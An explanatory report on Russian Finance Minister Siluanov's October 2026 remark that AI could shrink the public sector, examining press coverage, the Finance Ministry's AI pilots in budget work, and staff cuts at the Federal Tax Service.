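# Russian Finance Minister Siluanov's statement that AI may reduce civil servant numbers

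## What Siluanov said in October 2026

On 22 October 2026 Anton Siluanov, Russia's finance minister since 2011, said that artificial intelligence (AI) was already helping with government work and that people could now talk about having fewer workers in the public sector. He gave no figure or date. Russian news sites reported the remark the same day under headlines about civil servants.

In the published remark, Siluanov spoke about software doing tasks and about a smaller payroll, but did not explain how one would lead to the other. For the payroll to shrink, software has to save working time by taking over tasks that officials now do, and the savings have to be concentrated enough to make whole jobs unnecessary. Somebody then has to remove those jobs from the staff list, and the finance ministry has to keep the money instead of letting the agency spend it on something else. Any of these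 steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so an office can save thousands of hours and still end the year with the same number of employees.

### The remark itself

The fullest account is Life.ru's *ИИ уже работает в Минфине* ("AI is already at work in the Finance Ministry", 2026), a short item with a video clip. Life.ru is a Russian news site that receives financial support from the country's Ministry of Digital Development. The item directly quotes only one sentence from Siluanov on the subject, in which he called AI "already such a help" and said it was "quite possible to speak of reducing the size of the public sector".

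The rest is the reporter's paraphrase. According to Life.ru, Siluanov said AI is gradually becoming part of the everyday work of government bodies, though more slowly than he would like. He said the Finance Ministry and other agencies already use it for particular tasks, but he did not name the tasks or the other agencies.

The Russian word he used for "help", *podspor'e*, is a homely word for something that eases a person's load or adds to what they already have, so it would be an odd word for a replacement. He also said "quite possible to speak of" rather than "we will", so the sentence doesn't commit the ministry to anything.

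Life.ru did not report where Siluanov was speaking or what question, if any, he was answering. It tagged the item as exclusive, so its own reporter probably recorded him. The question matters more than the place. If Siluanov raised staff cuts unprompted, with a budget before parliament, he was testing an idea in public, but if a reporter suggested them, he may have agreed only out of politeness. His wording hints slightly at agreement, though the evidence is weak because it rests on one adverb. Before "quite possible" he said *deistvitel'no* ("indeed"), which Russian speakers often use when they accept something another person has just said.

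He also did not say whether a reduction would involve dismissals. The government can set a staff ceiling, which is the maximum number of posts an agency may have, including vacant ones. If an agency had 100 posts and 88 employees, for example, the government could lower its ceiling to 90 and announce a 10% reduction without dismissing anyone, because the agency would give up ten of its 12 vacancies. A minister who talks about reducing the size of the public sector could mean cutting vacant posts or dismissing employees. The report did not connect his words with Russia's 2024 decree on staff cuts.

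The term "AI" was just as loose. Some tools draft a letter or summarise a file when an official asks, and the official does the rest. An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that carries out several steps of a task, such as reading a request, checking it and drafting the reply. Drafting tools mostly make the same people faster, but agents could plausibly remove some of the handling between steps, and with it some posts. A claim about staff numbers therefore depends a good deal on which kind of tool the speaker means. The ministry had AI projects under way, three pilots according to *От тестов к практике* (Голубничая, 2026), but Siluanov did not refer to any of them in the quoted sentence.

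### "Public sector" and "civil servants"

Siluanov used the word *gossektor* (public sector), which covers everyone on the state's payroll, including teachers and doctors. The headlines instead referred to *gossluzhashchie* (civil servants), the much smaller group of officials who hold posts in government bodies.

Life.ru itself changed "public sector" to "civil servants" in its headline, but kept "public sector" in the caption of the video just below. Six hours later the news site ABN 24 published a rewrite without the video. *В Минфине допустили сокращение числа госслужащих* ("The Finance Ministry allows for a cut in the number of civil servants"; Ибрагимова, 2026) kept "public sector" in the opening line and in its paraphrase of the quotation, but changed the sentence that follows. Life.ru had written that the minister tied the prospect of fewer public-sector workers to wider use of AI,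 and the rewrite replaced "public-sector workers" with "civil servants". A reader who saw only the second article would reasonably think that he had talked about both.

Ibragimova also changed the tone by writing that Siluanov "warned" of a reduction. The quotation contains no warning, and a finance minister has obvious reasons to welcome a smaller payroll. ABN 24 also gave the page a separate browser-tab title with the words "who is in the firing line", although the article names no agency or profession.

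Neither site gave the size of the public sector or the civil service, so readers cannot tell how large a cut is being discussed. The two readings imply very different numbers. In a hypothetical state with 1,000 public employees, 100 of them civil servants, cutting the civil service by a tenth would remove ten posts. The same cut to the public sector would remove 100, as many as the entire civil service, and most of those would have to come from schools, hospitals and similar services.

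Civil servants also do different work from teachers and doctors. They spend much of their day reading, checking and writing documents, which language models are good at. Software may shorten teachers' and doctors' paperwork as well, but that wouldn't make them surplus, because classes still need a teacher in the room and hospital wards still need staff overnight.

Siluanov may well have meant civil servants, as the headlines said, since every use of AI he mentioned was in a ministry or another agency. But he said *gossektor* (public sector) without narrowing it, and a finance minister does think about the whole payroll. Because his only support for the idea came from government offices, the remark is very weak evidence about future staffing in schools or clinics.

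### A new rank and a budget in parliament

The day before, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had proposed changes to the government, with President Vladimir Putin's support, including a new combined post for Siluanov as deputy prime minister and finance minister. Российская газета's *Володин* (2026) reported this on 20 October. The newly elected State Duma, the lower house of parliament, still had to approve the post.

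On 19 October Siluanov met New People, one of the Duma's party groups. He told its members that government and parliament work together to oversee how effectively the state spends each rouble, as well as to distribute money, according to Life.ru's *«Мы все в одной лодке»* (2026). In the days before his remark about AI, he came no closer than this to discussing the cost of running the state.

The Duma unanimously approved Siluanov as deputy prime minister on 21 October. He talked to the deputies about the deficit, asset sales and the taxation of banks. Российская газета's account of the debate, *Госдума утвердила кандидатуру Силуанова на пост вице-премьера* (2026), does not mention AI. The session was friendly, and the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, thought it unfair that Siluanov had no Nobel Prize. Российская газета's *Госдума утвердила все кандидатуры на должности в кабмине. Главное*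 (2026) counts five people approved that day, four deputy prime ministers and one minister. The deputies had already approved Siluanov when he spoke about AI and staff, so he was not trying to win their votes with the remark.

Siluanov's promotion to deputy prime minister gives the remark a little more weight, because a finance minister with that rank could press other ministries harder on staff numbers. He did not say whether he intends to. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the promotion reflected a need for more coordination in financial matters, and Siluanov said a deputy prime minister has more scope to shape how the government as a whole manages its finances (Стуков, 2026, *ГД утвердила Силуанова на должность вице-премьера*).

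The timing is also weakly suggestive. The government sent the draft budget for 2027, with plans for 2028 and 2029, to the Duma on 30 September, according to *На льготную семейную ипотеку за 3 года потратят 1,6 трлн руб* (Мамаев, 2026). Российская газета reported that the first reading was due on 29 October and the second on 19 November. Siluanov spoke a week before the first reading. The budget has to assume a payroll for each of the three years, but in the published remark he did not say whether it assumed a smaller one because of AI. Saying that it did would have been the easiest way to turn a passing comment into a policy.

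### His other statements on AI

For most of the previous eighteen months, Siluanov had talked about AI in terms of economic growth. In an April 2025 statement to the International Monetary Fund's steering committee, published by bizon.ru, he wrote that wide adoption of AI would probably become a key driver of growth in the medium term, with considerable potential to raise productivity and incomes. That November, at a Financial University forum in Moscow, he argued that Russia must prepare for the gradual end of the hydrocarbon age. He predicted that AI would enter every sphere of life, including the military, and that whoever took the lead would be more successful. TASS's *AI has become clear trend in global economy* includes no remarks by him about officials.

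Siluanov was again optimistic about AI in his statement to the same IMF committee in October 2026, eight days before the remark on staff. He called AI the most important driver of world growth at a time of demographic problems and trade conflicts, but said that a few countries might monopolise the best of it, according to ПРАЙМ's *Силуанов назвал развитие ИИ важнейшим драйвером роста мировой экономики* (2026). The first-place ranking and the concern about monopoly were new, but he still did not mention the size of the state.

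Siluanov's October remarks about staff can be compared with what he said in September 2026, when the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of major economies, met in the United States. He said there that AI was a good tool for the state too, and that it takes on routine work, improves decisions and "frees up resources for more complex tasks". *Антон Силуанов сообщил о договорённостях стран G20 обмениваться данными по ИИ*, published by Говорит Москва, contains the quotation.

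In both the September and October remarks, AI relieves officials of work. In September the gain went into harder tasks, which suggests the same people doing better work, while in October it pointed to fewer people. A ministry can split the hours it saves between harder tasks and staff cuts, but Siluanov has not said how he would divide them. "Resources" is a vague word, and it might have covered money as well as people.

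Life.ru ended its October item by recalling that Siluanov had earlier thought it premature to hand budget preparation over to AI entirely. In his view, neural networks could help specialists with calculations and with processing requests, but could not make all the decisions on their own. Life.ru dated this view only as "earlier", so it cannot show whether he changed his mind. The view is compatible with his October remark. Read together, the two statements suggest that any reduction would fall on staff who do calculations and process requests, while human officials would still make the decisions.

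Nine days after the remark, he chaired a strategy session with representatives of Sber, Russia's largest bank, and Yandex, its best-known internet company. They discussed AI in the "Big Minfin", which is the Finance Ministry and the services and agencies under it, such as the Federal Tax Service and the Treasury. Век's *Силуанов обсудил со Сбером и Яндексом внедрение ИИ в работу Минфина* (2026) reported that he opened the meeting by describing AI as becoming a full working tool for employees. That description is closer to what he said in September than to what he said on 22 October.

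Siluanov's opinion of AI seems to have changed very little. In October he added a conclusion about staff numbers that his earlier statements do not contain. He gave it in one sentence, and it is unclear whether he was answering a question. The remark shows that he considers staff cuts acceptable to discuss, but it is weak evidence that the ministry had a plan for them.

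## How the Finance Ministry uses AI in budget work

The AI tools the Finance Ministry is testing mostly deal with other agencies' funding requests. Each year ministries and services submit these requests, Finance Ministry specialists check them, and those that pass go into the draft budget. Much of this work is reading documents on a deadline, so it is a sensible place to try language models.

Olga Borisova, an associate professor at the Russian government's Financial University, gave Golubnichaya of the news site ABN 24 the most detailed public description of the ministry's AI projects. She listed three pilots: an AI agent that checks requests for new budget lines, models that forecast revenue, and a tool that looks for duplicates among requests for extra money. Scholars from her university are helping to test the revenue models, so she probably knows those best, and she has some reason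 to speak well of them.

### Checking requests for budget lines

A target expenditure item is a budget line that ties money to a stated purpose. An agency that wants one has to apply to the ministry. In the pilot, an AI agent does the first check of the application, verifying and analysing the documents, while a specialist keeps the right to decide in non-standard situations.

Borisova did not describe what the agent produces. Presumably it is a short finding with a list of problems, such as a missing justification or a total that doesn't match its parts. She also did not say who decides the standard cases, which matters more for staff numbers. A specialist may still sign off every request but spend less time on the ordinary ones, or an ordinary request may pass without a specialist opening the file if the agent finds nothing wrong. The second arrangement would save far more labour, but it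 would also turn a checking tool into a decision-maker. The first is more likely, because the ministry's 2025 agreement with Sberbank left final decisions to the ministry's experts.

Deputy Finance Minister Nikolai Begchin told a ministry strategy session in late October that officials already use AI when they review these requests, according to РИА Новости's *Силуанов провел стратегическую сессию по применению ИИ в работе Минфина* (2026). He did not say how many requests the agent had checked, or whether specialists repeat its checks. If they do, the pilot may be adding to their work for now.

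### Forecasting revenue

The ministry uses the revenue models to find a "logically explainable" relationship between the figure it wants to predict and factors that might influence the state's income. Borisova did not list these factors, but the oil price and the exchange rate would be obvious candidates. The ministry plans to later display the forecasts visually and update them in real time. Officials presumably still choose the number that goes into the budget, since the government has to defend it in parliament.

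Requiring an explainable relationship makes sense. A model can fit past tax receipts very well because two series happened to rise together, then fail when they stop doing so. An official who can see why a forecast went up has some chance of noticing that the relationship is a coincidence. But the requirement may reduce accuracy if nobody can explain the best-fitting model.

Accounts differ slightly on how far the ministry has got with using AI to forecast revenue. On 1 October, Ведомости's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026) reported that the ministry's budget policy document for 2027–2029 included a plan to start using AI models to forecast federal revenue. By the end of the month, Begchin said the ministry already used AI for this, and a day later Borisova said the models were being tested. All three could be right if the ministry runs the models alongside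 its usual forecast without relying on them.

The Ministry of Digital Development had been more cautious. In July 2025 it drafted rules for a voluntary experiment with generative AI (AI that produces text and other content) in federal and regional agencies. The draft allowed document processing but barred using the technology to predict social and economic processes, because nobody could assign its errors to a particular official, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Service* (2025). Revenue depends heavily on such processes, so the concern about who answers for a bad forecast also applies to the Finance Ministry's models. Such a rule may not cover them, however, since forecasting models can be ordinary statistical models that output numbers.

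Better forecasts would probably have little effect on staff numbers. They mainly help with the budget, since a government that expects too much revenue has to borrow more or cut spending in the middle of the year. The forecasters are also likely to be a small group compared with everyone who handles requests.

### Finding duplicate measures

Borisova also described a tool for reviewing agencies' requests for additional funding. It will look for duplicate measures, compare each proposal with measures already in force and analyse the history of earlier ones. An official would then have to judge whether an overlap is real and whether the new measure deserves the money anyway, since the government may have intended, for example, to give the same farmers two subsidies.

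This looks like the least advanced pilot. Borisova described the tool in the future tense, and Begchin did not name it among the uses already running, although he mentioned "other work processes", which could include it.

A language model is better suited to comparing measures than a keyword search, because two agencies can describe the same programme in different words. Such comparisons also fit the ministry's current priorities. In March 2026 Siluanov said the government was revising earlier spending decisions and using "zero-based budgeting", according to Interfax's *Russian govt actively working on budget expenditures* (2026). Under zero-based budgeting, an agency must justify its spending afresh instead of starting from last year's amount. Checking those justifications requires knowing what the state already pays for, which is a lot for one specialist to remember.

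Savings on programmes could be much larger than any saving on wages. Suppose the tool helps an official stop one duplicate programme worth 400 million roubles a year. If employing an official costs 2 million roubles a year, the ministry saves as much as it would by cutting 200 posts, without cutting any. AI could therefore pay for itself in budget work without supporting Siluanov's statement that it may reduce the number of civil servants.

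### One request from agency to decision

In a hypothetical case, the culture ministry wants 400 million roubles to buy computers for village libraries. It has no budget line for this and no spare money, so it needs both a new target expenditure item and an extra allocation.

Without the tools, a Finance Ministry specialist reads the application, checks that the documents are complete, adds up the figures and considers the justification. If something is wrong, the specialist sends the papers back. Somebody then has to search files, ask colleagues and rely on memory to find out whether another programme already buys computers for libraries. A more senior official decides whether the request goes forward, based partly on how much revenue the ministry expects.

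The budget schedule leaves little time for corrections. On 27 August 2025 Siluanov said the Finance Ministry was still preparing its proposals and that the government would consider the budget in mid-September, according to TASS's *Cabinet to discuss draft budget for next year in mid-September* (2025). The government sent the draft to the State Duma on 29 September, according to Минфин России's *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (2025). The Gaidar Institute's *Monitoring of Russia's Economic Outlook* (2025) gives 18 November as the date of the second reading. The culture ministry may have only days to fix any papers returned for correction in late August.

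With the tools, the agent checks the application before the specialist does, and the duplicate search lists similar measures. The revenue models help estimate how much money is available to distribute. The specialist starts with a file that software has already sorted and annotated, which should be quicker but also adds steps where mistakes can happen. The ministry has not published its safeguards, so the last column of the table lists who is best placed to notice each mistake.

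| Where the error enters | Example | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's request | The request is for 400 million roubles, but the items add up to 380 million | The agent or the specialist |
| First check, false alarm | The agent reports a missing document that is there under another name | The specialist or the culture ministry |
| First check, missed fault | The agent passes a request that cites an outdated legal act | The specialist, but only by reading requests that the agent has passed |
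| Sorting of requests | The agent treats an unusual request as a standard one | A specialist who rechecks standard requests |
| Duplicate search, false match | The tool treats the library computers as a copy of a school programme | The culture ministry, which would object |
| Duplicate search, missed match | The tool overlooks a programme that already equips the same libraries | Auditors, perhaps after the money has gone |
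| Revenue forecast | The models predict too much income | The Finance Ministry, once actual receipts fall short |

Mistakes that hurt the culture ministry are fairly easy to find because its officials will complain about them, but they have no reason to complain about a mistake in their favour. If the Finance Ministry judged the tools by the number of complaints, it would therefore miss the errors that cost the budget money.

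Specialists could reread every request the agent passes, but then the ministry would save little time. They could also check a sample. Suppose the agent passes 900 requests, 18 of them with a serious fault, and a specialist rereads 50 chosen at random. On average, the specialist will find one of the 18. This takes little time and gives a rough idea of the error rate, but it leaves most of the faulty requests in the budget. Rereading more requests would catch more faults but save less time, and how many the ministry chooses to reread will largely decide whether any staff become surplus.

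### Routing documents in two minutes

Borisova also described a plan for an AI agent to handle the ministry's *rospis' dokumentov*, which here means deciding who should deal with an incoming document and passing it on. She said the agent would cut the time for this from 7 minutes to 2.

The figure comes from a lecturer describing what the ministry hopes to achieve. She did not say who timed the 7 minutes, how many documents the ministry handles or what the remaining 2 minutes cover. An official would probably spend those 2 minutes reading and confirming a suggested recipient.

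The estimate also seems to leave out the time spent correcting mistakes. If the agent sent one document in ten to the wrong department and each took 20 minutes to correct, the average time per document would rise from 2 minutes to 4, and the saving would fall from 5 minutes to 3. Officials also misroute documents, so a fair comparison would include the time spent correcting their errors in the 7 minutes.

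Routing is still a good candidate for automation. It recurs constantly, the possible answers are limited, and errors are usually noticed because a department that receives the wrong document sends it back. But Borisova said the ministry would direct the freed resources to more complex tasks, and Siluanov said nearly the same at the G20 meeting in September. She did not mention removing posts, and minutes saved across many employees' days do not easily add up to a whole post.

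### From the Sberbank agreement to the October session

In June 2025, before the present pilots began, Siluanov and Sberbank's head, Herman Gref, signed an agreement on joint research into budget management. It provided for a multi-agent system built on Sberbank's language model, GigaChat. In such a system, several AI agents divide up a task and pass results to one another. www1.ru's *Минфин и Сбер договорились о сотрудничестве в области ИИ для управления бюджетным процессом* (2025) reported that the system would speed up budget approvals by automating data preparation and checking.

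The agreement also included a more ambitious plan for generative AI to assess applications against current projects and national priorities, with the ministry's experts making the final decisions. Comparing a request with current projects is close to what the duplicate search is meant to do. But weighing it against national priorities requires judging whether the money is well spent, and Borisova's description of the pilots includes nothing like that. The ministry may have dropped or postponed that aim, or she may have left it out.

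Siluanov said at the time that an earlier pilot with Sberbank had succeeded, with an AI agent reducing the load on ministry staff in peak periods "in some cases by up to 70%". This seems to be the only figure he or the ministry has given for an actual effect. It is hard to use because it describes the best result, and he did not explain how the ministry measured load. If checking requests takes 10 hours of a 50-hour week at the busiest time of year, a 70% cut in that task saves 7 hours, or 14% of the week, and less once the rush is over. Although the figure is good evidence that someone at the ministry found the agent useful, it is weak evidence of how many staff the ministry needs.

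The planned cut from 7 minutes to 2 is also about 70%, but neither figure supports the other, because the planned cut is for a future document-routing system and the earlier figure is for past work on the budget.

Gref said at the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok that September that the ministry would introduce a "full-fledged" multi-agent system with many more functions that year. He expected a "very good result" by the end of the year, according to TASS's *Finance Ministry to introduce AI assistants to improve working processes*. He heads the company supplying the system, which gave him reason to be optimistic.

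More than a year later, at the October 2026 session, Sberbank's representatives presented their work on multi-agent systems for larger and more complex budget tasks. РИА Новости does not report that such a system was running at the ministry. Parts of it may have been running, but Begchin's examples of AI in use were individual tasks, and Borisova described the request checker as a single agent. The full system that Gref promised for 2025 seems to have taken longer than he expected.

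A chain of agents is harder to get right than a single agent because each step can introduce an error. For the library request, one agent might extract the figures, another check them against the rules, a third search for similar programmes and a fourth draft an opinion. If each is right 95% of the time and nothing corrects mistakes along the way, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. Results can improve if the agents check one another's work or a person reviews the work partway through. Sberbank has not said publicly how it would divide the work or where ministry staff would step in.

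### What Siluanov asked for

At the session reported on 31 October, Siluanov said the ministry needed comprehensive AI solutions built deeply into its working processes. He wanted AI to act as an assistant and to provide a "second opinion". He said it could help analyse state support measures, prepare forecasts, work with documents and handle appeals.

Using AI as an assistant reduces an official's workload because the software does part of the job. Using it as a second opinion may improve the decision but saves no time and may add some, because the official first reaches a view and then compares it with the software's. An official who reads the software's answer first will tend to lean towards it, so the ministry no longer has two independent opinions. With the request checker, the agent goes first, which saves time but means it isn't really a second opinion.

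Зайнудинова's *Антон Силуанов: Минфин начнет полноценно применять ИИ к новому бюджетному циклу* (2026), in the magazine Эксперт, reports that Siluanov told the meeting to identify the processes where AI would have the greatest effect and set priorities, so that the ministry would be making full use of AI in its main areas of work by the next budget cycle. His main condition was data security.

The draft budget for 2027–2029 was already before the Duma, so the next cycle should produce the budget for 2028–2030. If the government keeps to its usual calendar, it will submit that draft around the end of September 2027, and the specialists will do much of their checking in the months before. This leaves the ministry well under a year to prepare. The deadline is realistic for a document checker that officials already use, but much tighter for a multi-agent system that handles the harder parts of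 the budget. Siluanov did not define "full use", so the ministry could meet the target with much less than Gref described.

About a week after saying on 22 October that one could speak of reducing the public sector, Siluanov instructed his ministry to find the processes where AI would help most. A reliable estimate of surplus posts would have to come after that work.

Зайнудинова reports that representatives of Sberbank and Yandex showed tools for preparing briefing notes and reports, making forecasts, checking information, comparing documents and analysing contracts. The Treasury, the tax service and other bodies under the ministry presented their own projects. Most of the companies' tools are general office software that a bank could also use, and their effect will depend on how often officials need them and how much of the output officials have to correct.

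### Missing figures

Siluanov said he wanted successful practices to spread and to produce a "measurable effect" across public finance management, but he did not say how it would be measured. The ministry published an account of the session on its website, and the passages that the press quoted contain no accuracy rate, cost or staffing figure for any of the tools. The ministry does not appear to have released any such figures since.

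The draft budget sets aside over 35 billion roubles across 2027–2029 for the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", according to РИА Новости's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026). This is the closest available figure for the cost of the Finance Ministry's AI tools, but the project covers far more than the ministry. No published breakdown shows how much of the money, if any, would pay for those tools, so outsiders cannot compare their cost with the wages they might save.

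Finance ministries elsewhere may have similar trouble showing results. In its 2025 paper *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, headed part of the chapter on impact and lessons "An elusive impact".

The revenue models will be the easiest to judge. The ministry could publish the AI forecast beside its usual one, and by early 2028 anyone could compare both with actual 2027 revenue. To test the request checker, specialists would have to recheck a sample of requests without knowing what the agent had found, and record how long the work took with and without the agent. The ministry could do this during the 2027 budget round, when it will have new requests to check.

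## Automation and staff numbers at the tax service and other agencies

The Federal Tax Service (ФНС in Russian) is the closest Russian example of what Siluanov described. It has been automating its work for more than a decade and has about 75,000 fewer employees than in 2010. The service belongs to the Finance Ministry group, and Siluanov approves its annual report. Prime Minister Mishustin ran it from 2010 to 2020.

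Daniil Egorov, the head of the tax service, said in an interview carried by the press on 2 October 2026, less than three weeks before Siluanov's remark, that its staff had fallen from 167,000 in 2010 to 92,000 (Эксперт, *Численность сотрудников ФНС с 2010 года сократилась почти вдвое*). The drop is good evidence that a large Russian agency can shrink a great deal and still collect taxes, but much weaker evidence that AI can shrink one, because most of the software involved follows fixed rules and a lot else changed at the service over those years.

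### A slow fall, then a sudden one

The fall from 167,000 to 92,000 over 16 years is 45%, or a factor of 1.8, an average of about 3.7% a year. Lenta.ru's report, Акулов's *Ключевое российское ведомство резко урезало штат* (2026), understated this in its opening, which described staff as having fallen "almost one and a half times", although its subheading gave 45%. A fall by a factor of 1.5 would be one third, or about 2.5% a year.

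But the fall seems to have been uneven. *Итоги деятельности ФНС России* (2026), the service's overview of its 2025 results, gives an actual headcount of more than 112,000. If that figure and Egorov's cover the same staff, the service lost about 20,000 people, or 18% of its staff, in the first nine months of 2026. Over the previous 15 years it had lost an average of about 2.6% a year. The odd phrase at Lenta.ru may come from an earlier ratio, since 167,000 is 1.49 times the older headcount of 112,000.

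The two figures may not be comparable. The 112,000 figure is the number of people employed, while the 92,000 could be the number of posts on the new staff list, or could leave out some category of employee. But the service received 98,394 valid answers to a staff loyalty survey in 2025. Unless some people answered twice, it had more than 92,000 employees then, so at least part of the recent drop is probably real.

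The comparison with 2010 slightly understates the fall in staff, because the service has since expanded into the Ukrainian regions that Russia annexed in 2022. It had 2,200 employees at 72 sites there, according to ФНС России's *Отчет об исполнении плана деятельности Федеральной налоговой службы за 2025 год*. Without them, the fall would be about 46%.

Software that takes over tasks one by one would more naturally produce the slow decline. Automation may have made the 18% cut in nine months possible, but someone had to decide to make a cut that fast and when to make it. Egorov told Эксперт that this latest cut was one of the service's most difficult projects and took almost two years to prepare. His staff worked out how many people each function needed in each region, taking into account the workload, the local economy and the number of operations.

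### How the tax software works

The service does much of its work in one central system, AIS Nalog-3. When officials in different regions use the same system, a manager can send a case from a busy office to a quieter one without mailing a file. In December 2025 the service introduced a module that spreads taxpayers' complaints across offices in this way, which evens out the workload.

Value added tax (VAT) is the clearest example of what such a system can do, because every invoice affects the tax of two companies. Suppose a wholesaler sells goods to a shop and charges 200,000 roubles of VAT. The wholesaler owes that money to the state, and the shop subtracts the same amount from the VAT on its own sales. Both companies list the invoice in their returns, and the system tries to match the two entries. If the shop claims 200,000 roubles and the wholesaler has reported nothing, the system flags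 the gap and the tax service asks for an explanation. An inspector has to look closely only if the explanation doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

Matching lets inspectors start from a list of discrepancies instead of choosing companies to check and then asking their suppliers for documents. On 1 February 2026, discrepancies amounted to 0.49% of all VAT deductions, according to the service's overview.

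But matching only tests whether two records agree. If a company sells invoices for goods that never existed and both sides report them, the records agree. Russians call this "paper VAT". РБК's *Глава ФНС раскрыл суммы в работе по площадке «бумажного» НДС* (2026) reports that Egorov said in November 2026 that the service was working on 168 billion roubles of damage to the budget from one such network. Such cases, which need investigators to find out whether any goods were delivered, are likely to take up a growing share of the remaining work.

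Before the single tax account, accountants filled in separate payment orders with budget codes that kept changing. If one made a mistake, an inspector had to find the payment and return it, and the accountant started again. Companies now pay into one account, and the tax service divides the money among taxes and budgets. In an interview with Гринкевич and Тимаков, *«Наша задача — не занимать время человека там, где процесс можно автоматизировать»* (2026), Egorov said errors had fallen tenfold.

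The service has taken automation furthest in an experimental tax regime for small businesses, the automated simplified system. The service calculates the tax from data that banks and cash registers send in, so the business does not file the usual return. The regime had 43,100 taxpayers in 2025, while Russia's register of small and medium-sized businesses had 6.8 million entries, so the regime can't yet have removed much work. For individuals, the service plans to grant all tax benefits through a simplified procedure in 2027, according to РИА Новости's *ФНС в 2027 году завершит перевод всех льгот для физлиц* (2026).

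Not all of this automation saves officials' time. Egorov said the service often takes over a task from the taxpayer and automates it on its own side. "The work remains, but moves to another place," he said. A business owner who no longer fills in a return saves time, but the service must run the calculation and answer complaints when the result is wrong. Automation can therefore be worthwhile for the economy while freeing few posts at the agency that pays for it.

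These systems compare numbers, apply rates and follow rules written in advance, so none of them needs a language model. Most also rely on a law that requires companies or banks to send data in a fixed format, which is a large part of why they work so well. The budget requests that the Finance Ministry's pilots check have no such format.

By 2024, digital technology had been the tax authorities' key tool for over ten years, according to *Эволюция содержательного наполнения сервисной функции налоговых органов* (Гончаренко and Краюшкин, 2024). It had that role well before ChatGPT made language models widely known at the end of 2022.

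### Robots, a chatbot and AI assistants

In 2025 the tax service developed 28 software robots, small programs that carry out a routine operation in place of an employee, and estimated that they could save 967 person-years of work. A person-year here is presumably one employee's working time for a year.

That is a respectable saving for 28 small programs, at about 35 person-years each, but the total is less than 1% of the service's staff and about a twentieth of the apparent drop in 2026. The service called the effect "potential", so the figure assumes that every office uses the robots fully. Another 29 robots were in development. Older systems such as VAT matching have surely saved far more labour, but the overview gives no figure for them.

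The robots came from a scheme in which local offices propose routine operations to automate. Of 135 proposals sent to head office, specialists there had approved 41 and turned down 37, and were still considering the rest. They refused proposals mainly because the proposal needed more work, the operation was not routine, or the central system could already do it. The last reason means that some employees were doing by hand what their software already offered.

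The service's chatbot is closer to what most people now mean by AI, although the overview does not say what technology it uses. It held 1.8 million conversations in 2025, drawing on 2,439 prepared answers. In the conversations the service checked, it answered correctly 94% of the time. If those were typical, about 108,000 conversations included a wrong answer, and some of the people who received one presumably called or wrote to an inspector afterwards. The other conversations may have replaced calls to inspectors, or they may have involved questions that people would not have bothered to ask an inspector.

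Public reports of AI assistants for paperwork are more recent. РИА Новости reported that the tax service demonstrated assistants for office correspondence and electronic documents at Siluanov's strategy session on 31 October 2026. Egorov had announced the figure of 92,000 a month earlier. The service may have been using the assistants for some time before the demonstration, but training was still limited. In 2025, 649 employees of its local offices took a course on AI, out of more than 112,000 staff.

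So the assistants can't account for the long decline since 2010, and they are unlikely to account for much of the drop in 2026. They might contribute to the next drop. Correspondence is one of the areas that fixed rules handle badly, because people describe the same problem in many different ways.

### Why else staff might have fallen

Egorov attributed the cuts to streamlining and automation, according to Lenta.ru. As head of the agency, he was in a position to know, but he also had an incentive to credit modernisation rather than low pay or an order from above.

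Changes in the law have removed much work. Until November 2025 the service generally had to go to court to collect a tax debt from an individual. It can now take the money from the debtor's bank account after a warning, unless the debtor objects. Egorov said that court cases against individuals had fallen 40-fold, from about 4 million to about 120,000, as reported in Кашеварова's *В ФНС сообщили о сокращении налоговых споров в судах* (2026). Those two numbers give a factor of about 33, so at least one of the figures is rough. Even if an official spent only ten minutes on each case, 3.9 million fewer cases would save 650,000 hours, or roughly 350 full-time employees. Software helps process the debits, but this saving was possible only because the law stopped requiring a judge.

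The number of tax debtors has also fallen by a factor of 3.2 in three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число налоговых должников в России за три года снизилось в 3,2 раза* (2026). Collecting tax debts should therefore require fewer staff.

Audit policy has also changed. Tax officials in the Arkhangelsk region and the neighbouring Nenets district made 518 on-site audits in 2010 and only 25 in 2024, according to the regional office, УФНС по Архангельской области и Ненецкому автономному округу (2025), which attributed the drop to choosing targets by risk. Automation explains part of the drop, because software that spots suspicious returns lets inspectors do more of their work without visits. But the service also wanted to disturb businesses less, and it could have reduced visits without software. Desk analysis now brings in more money than visits do, accounting for 310 billion of the 496 billion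 roubles the two produced in 2025.

Egorov also described moving work between regions. Workloads are heaviest in large regions, where labour costs most, so the service is setting up centralised units where costs are lowest. A central unit can do the same work with fewer people because it specialises and doesn't stand idle when one region is quiet. Merging two local inspections similarly removes the need for a second head and a second personnel department. Egorov did not say how many posts these changes eliminated.

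The effect of pay on staff numbers is harder to assess. Average nominal wages in Russia rose 13.5% in 2025, and an agency that can't keep up will lose people whether or not it automates. Egorov said he had to free up money for wages because otherwise "the strongest and most mobile" would leave. He did not say how many of the 75,000 retired, resigned or lost their jobs, or how many vacancies the service abolished.

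He plans to spend the freed wages on keeping good employees. If the service keeps its whole wage budget and its staff has fallen from 112,000 to 92,000, it can raise average pay by about 22%. That may well be a sensible use of the money, but the best Russian example of a shrinking agency might then save the budget nothing on wages, at least from the latest cut.

His account could also mean that the staff cuts come first and automation is then needed to make the remaining jobs bearable. Lenta.ru quotes him as saying that specialisation and automation *will* lower costs and remove excess load, so that the service does not end up with an "overloaded employee". The service studied workload in 2025, collecting 12,113 answers from its staff in Siberia, but its overview does not give the results.

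However, the tax service also gained work while losing 45% of its staff. In 2017 it took over the collection of social insurance contributions, which brought in 14.9 trillion roubles in 2025. It runs the national register of births, marriages and deaths, and a population register that handled 234.5 million electronic requests in 2025. It also issued 5.5 million electronic signatures that year. By any ordinary measure the service has become much more productive, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without computers.

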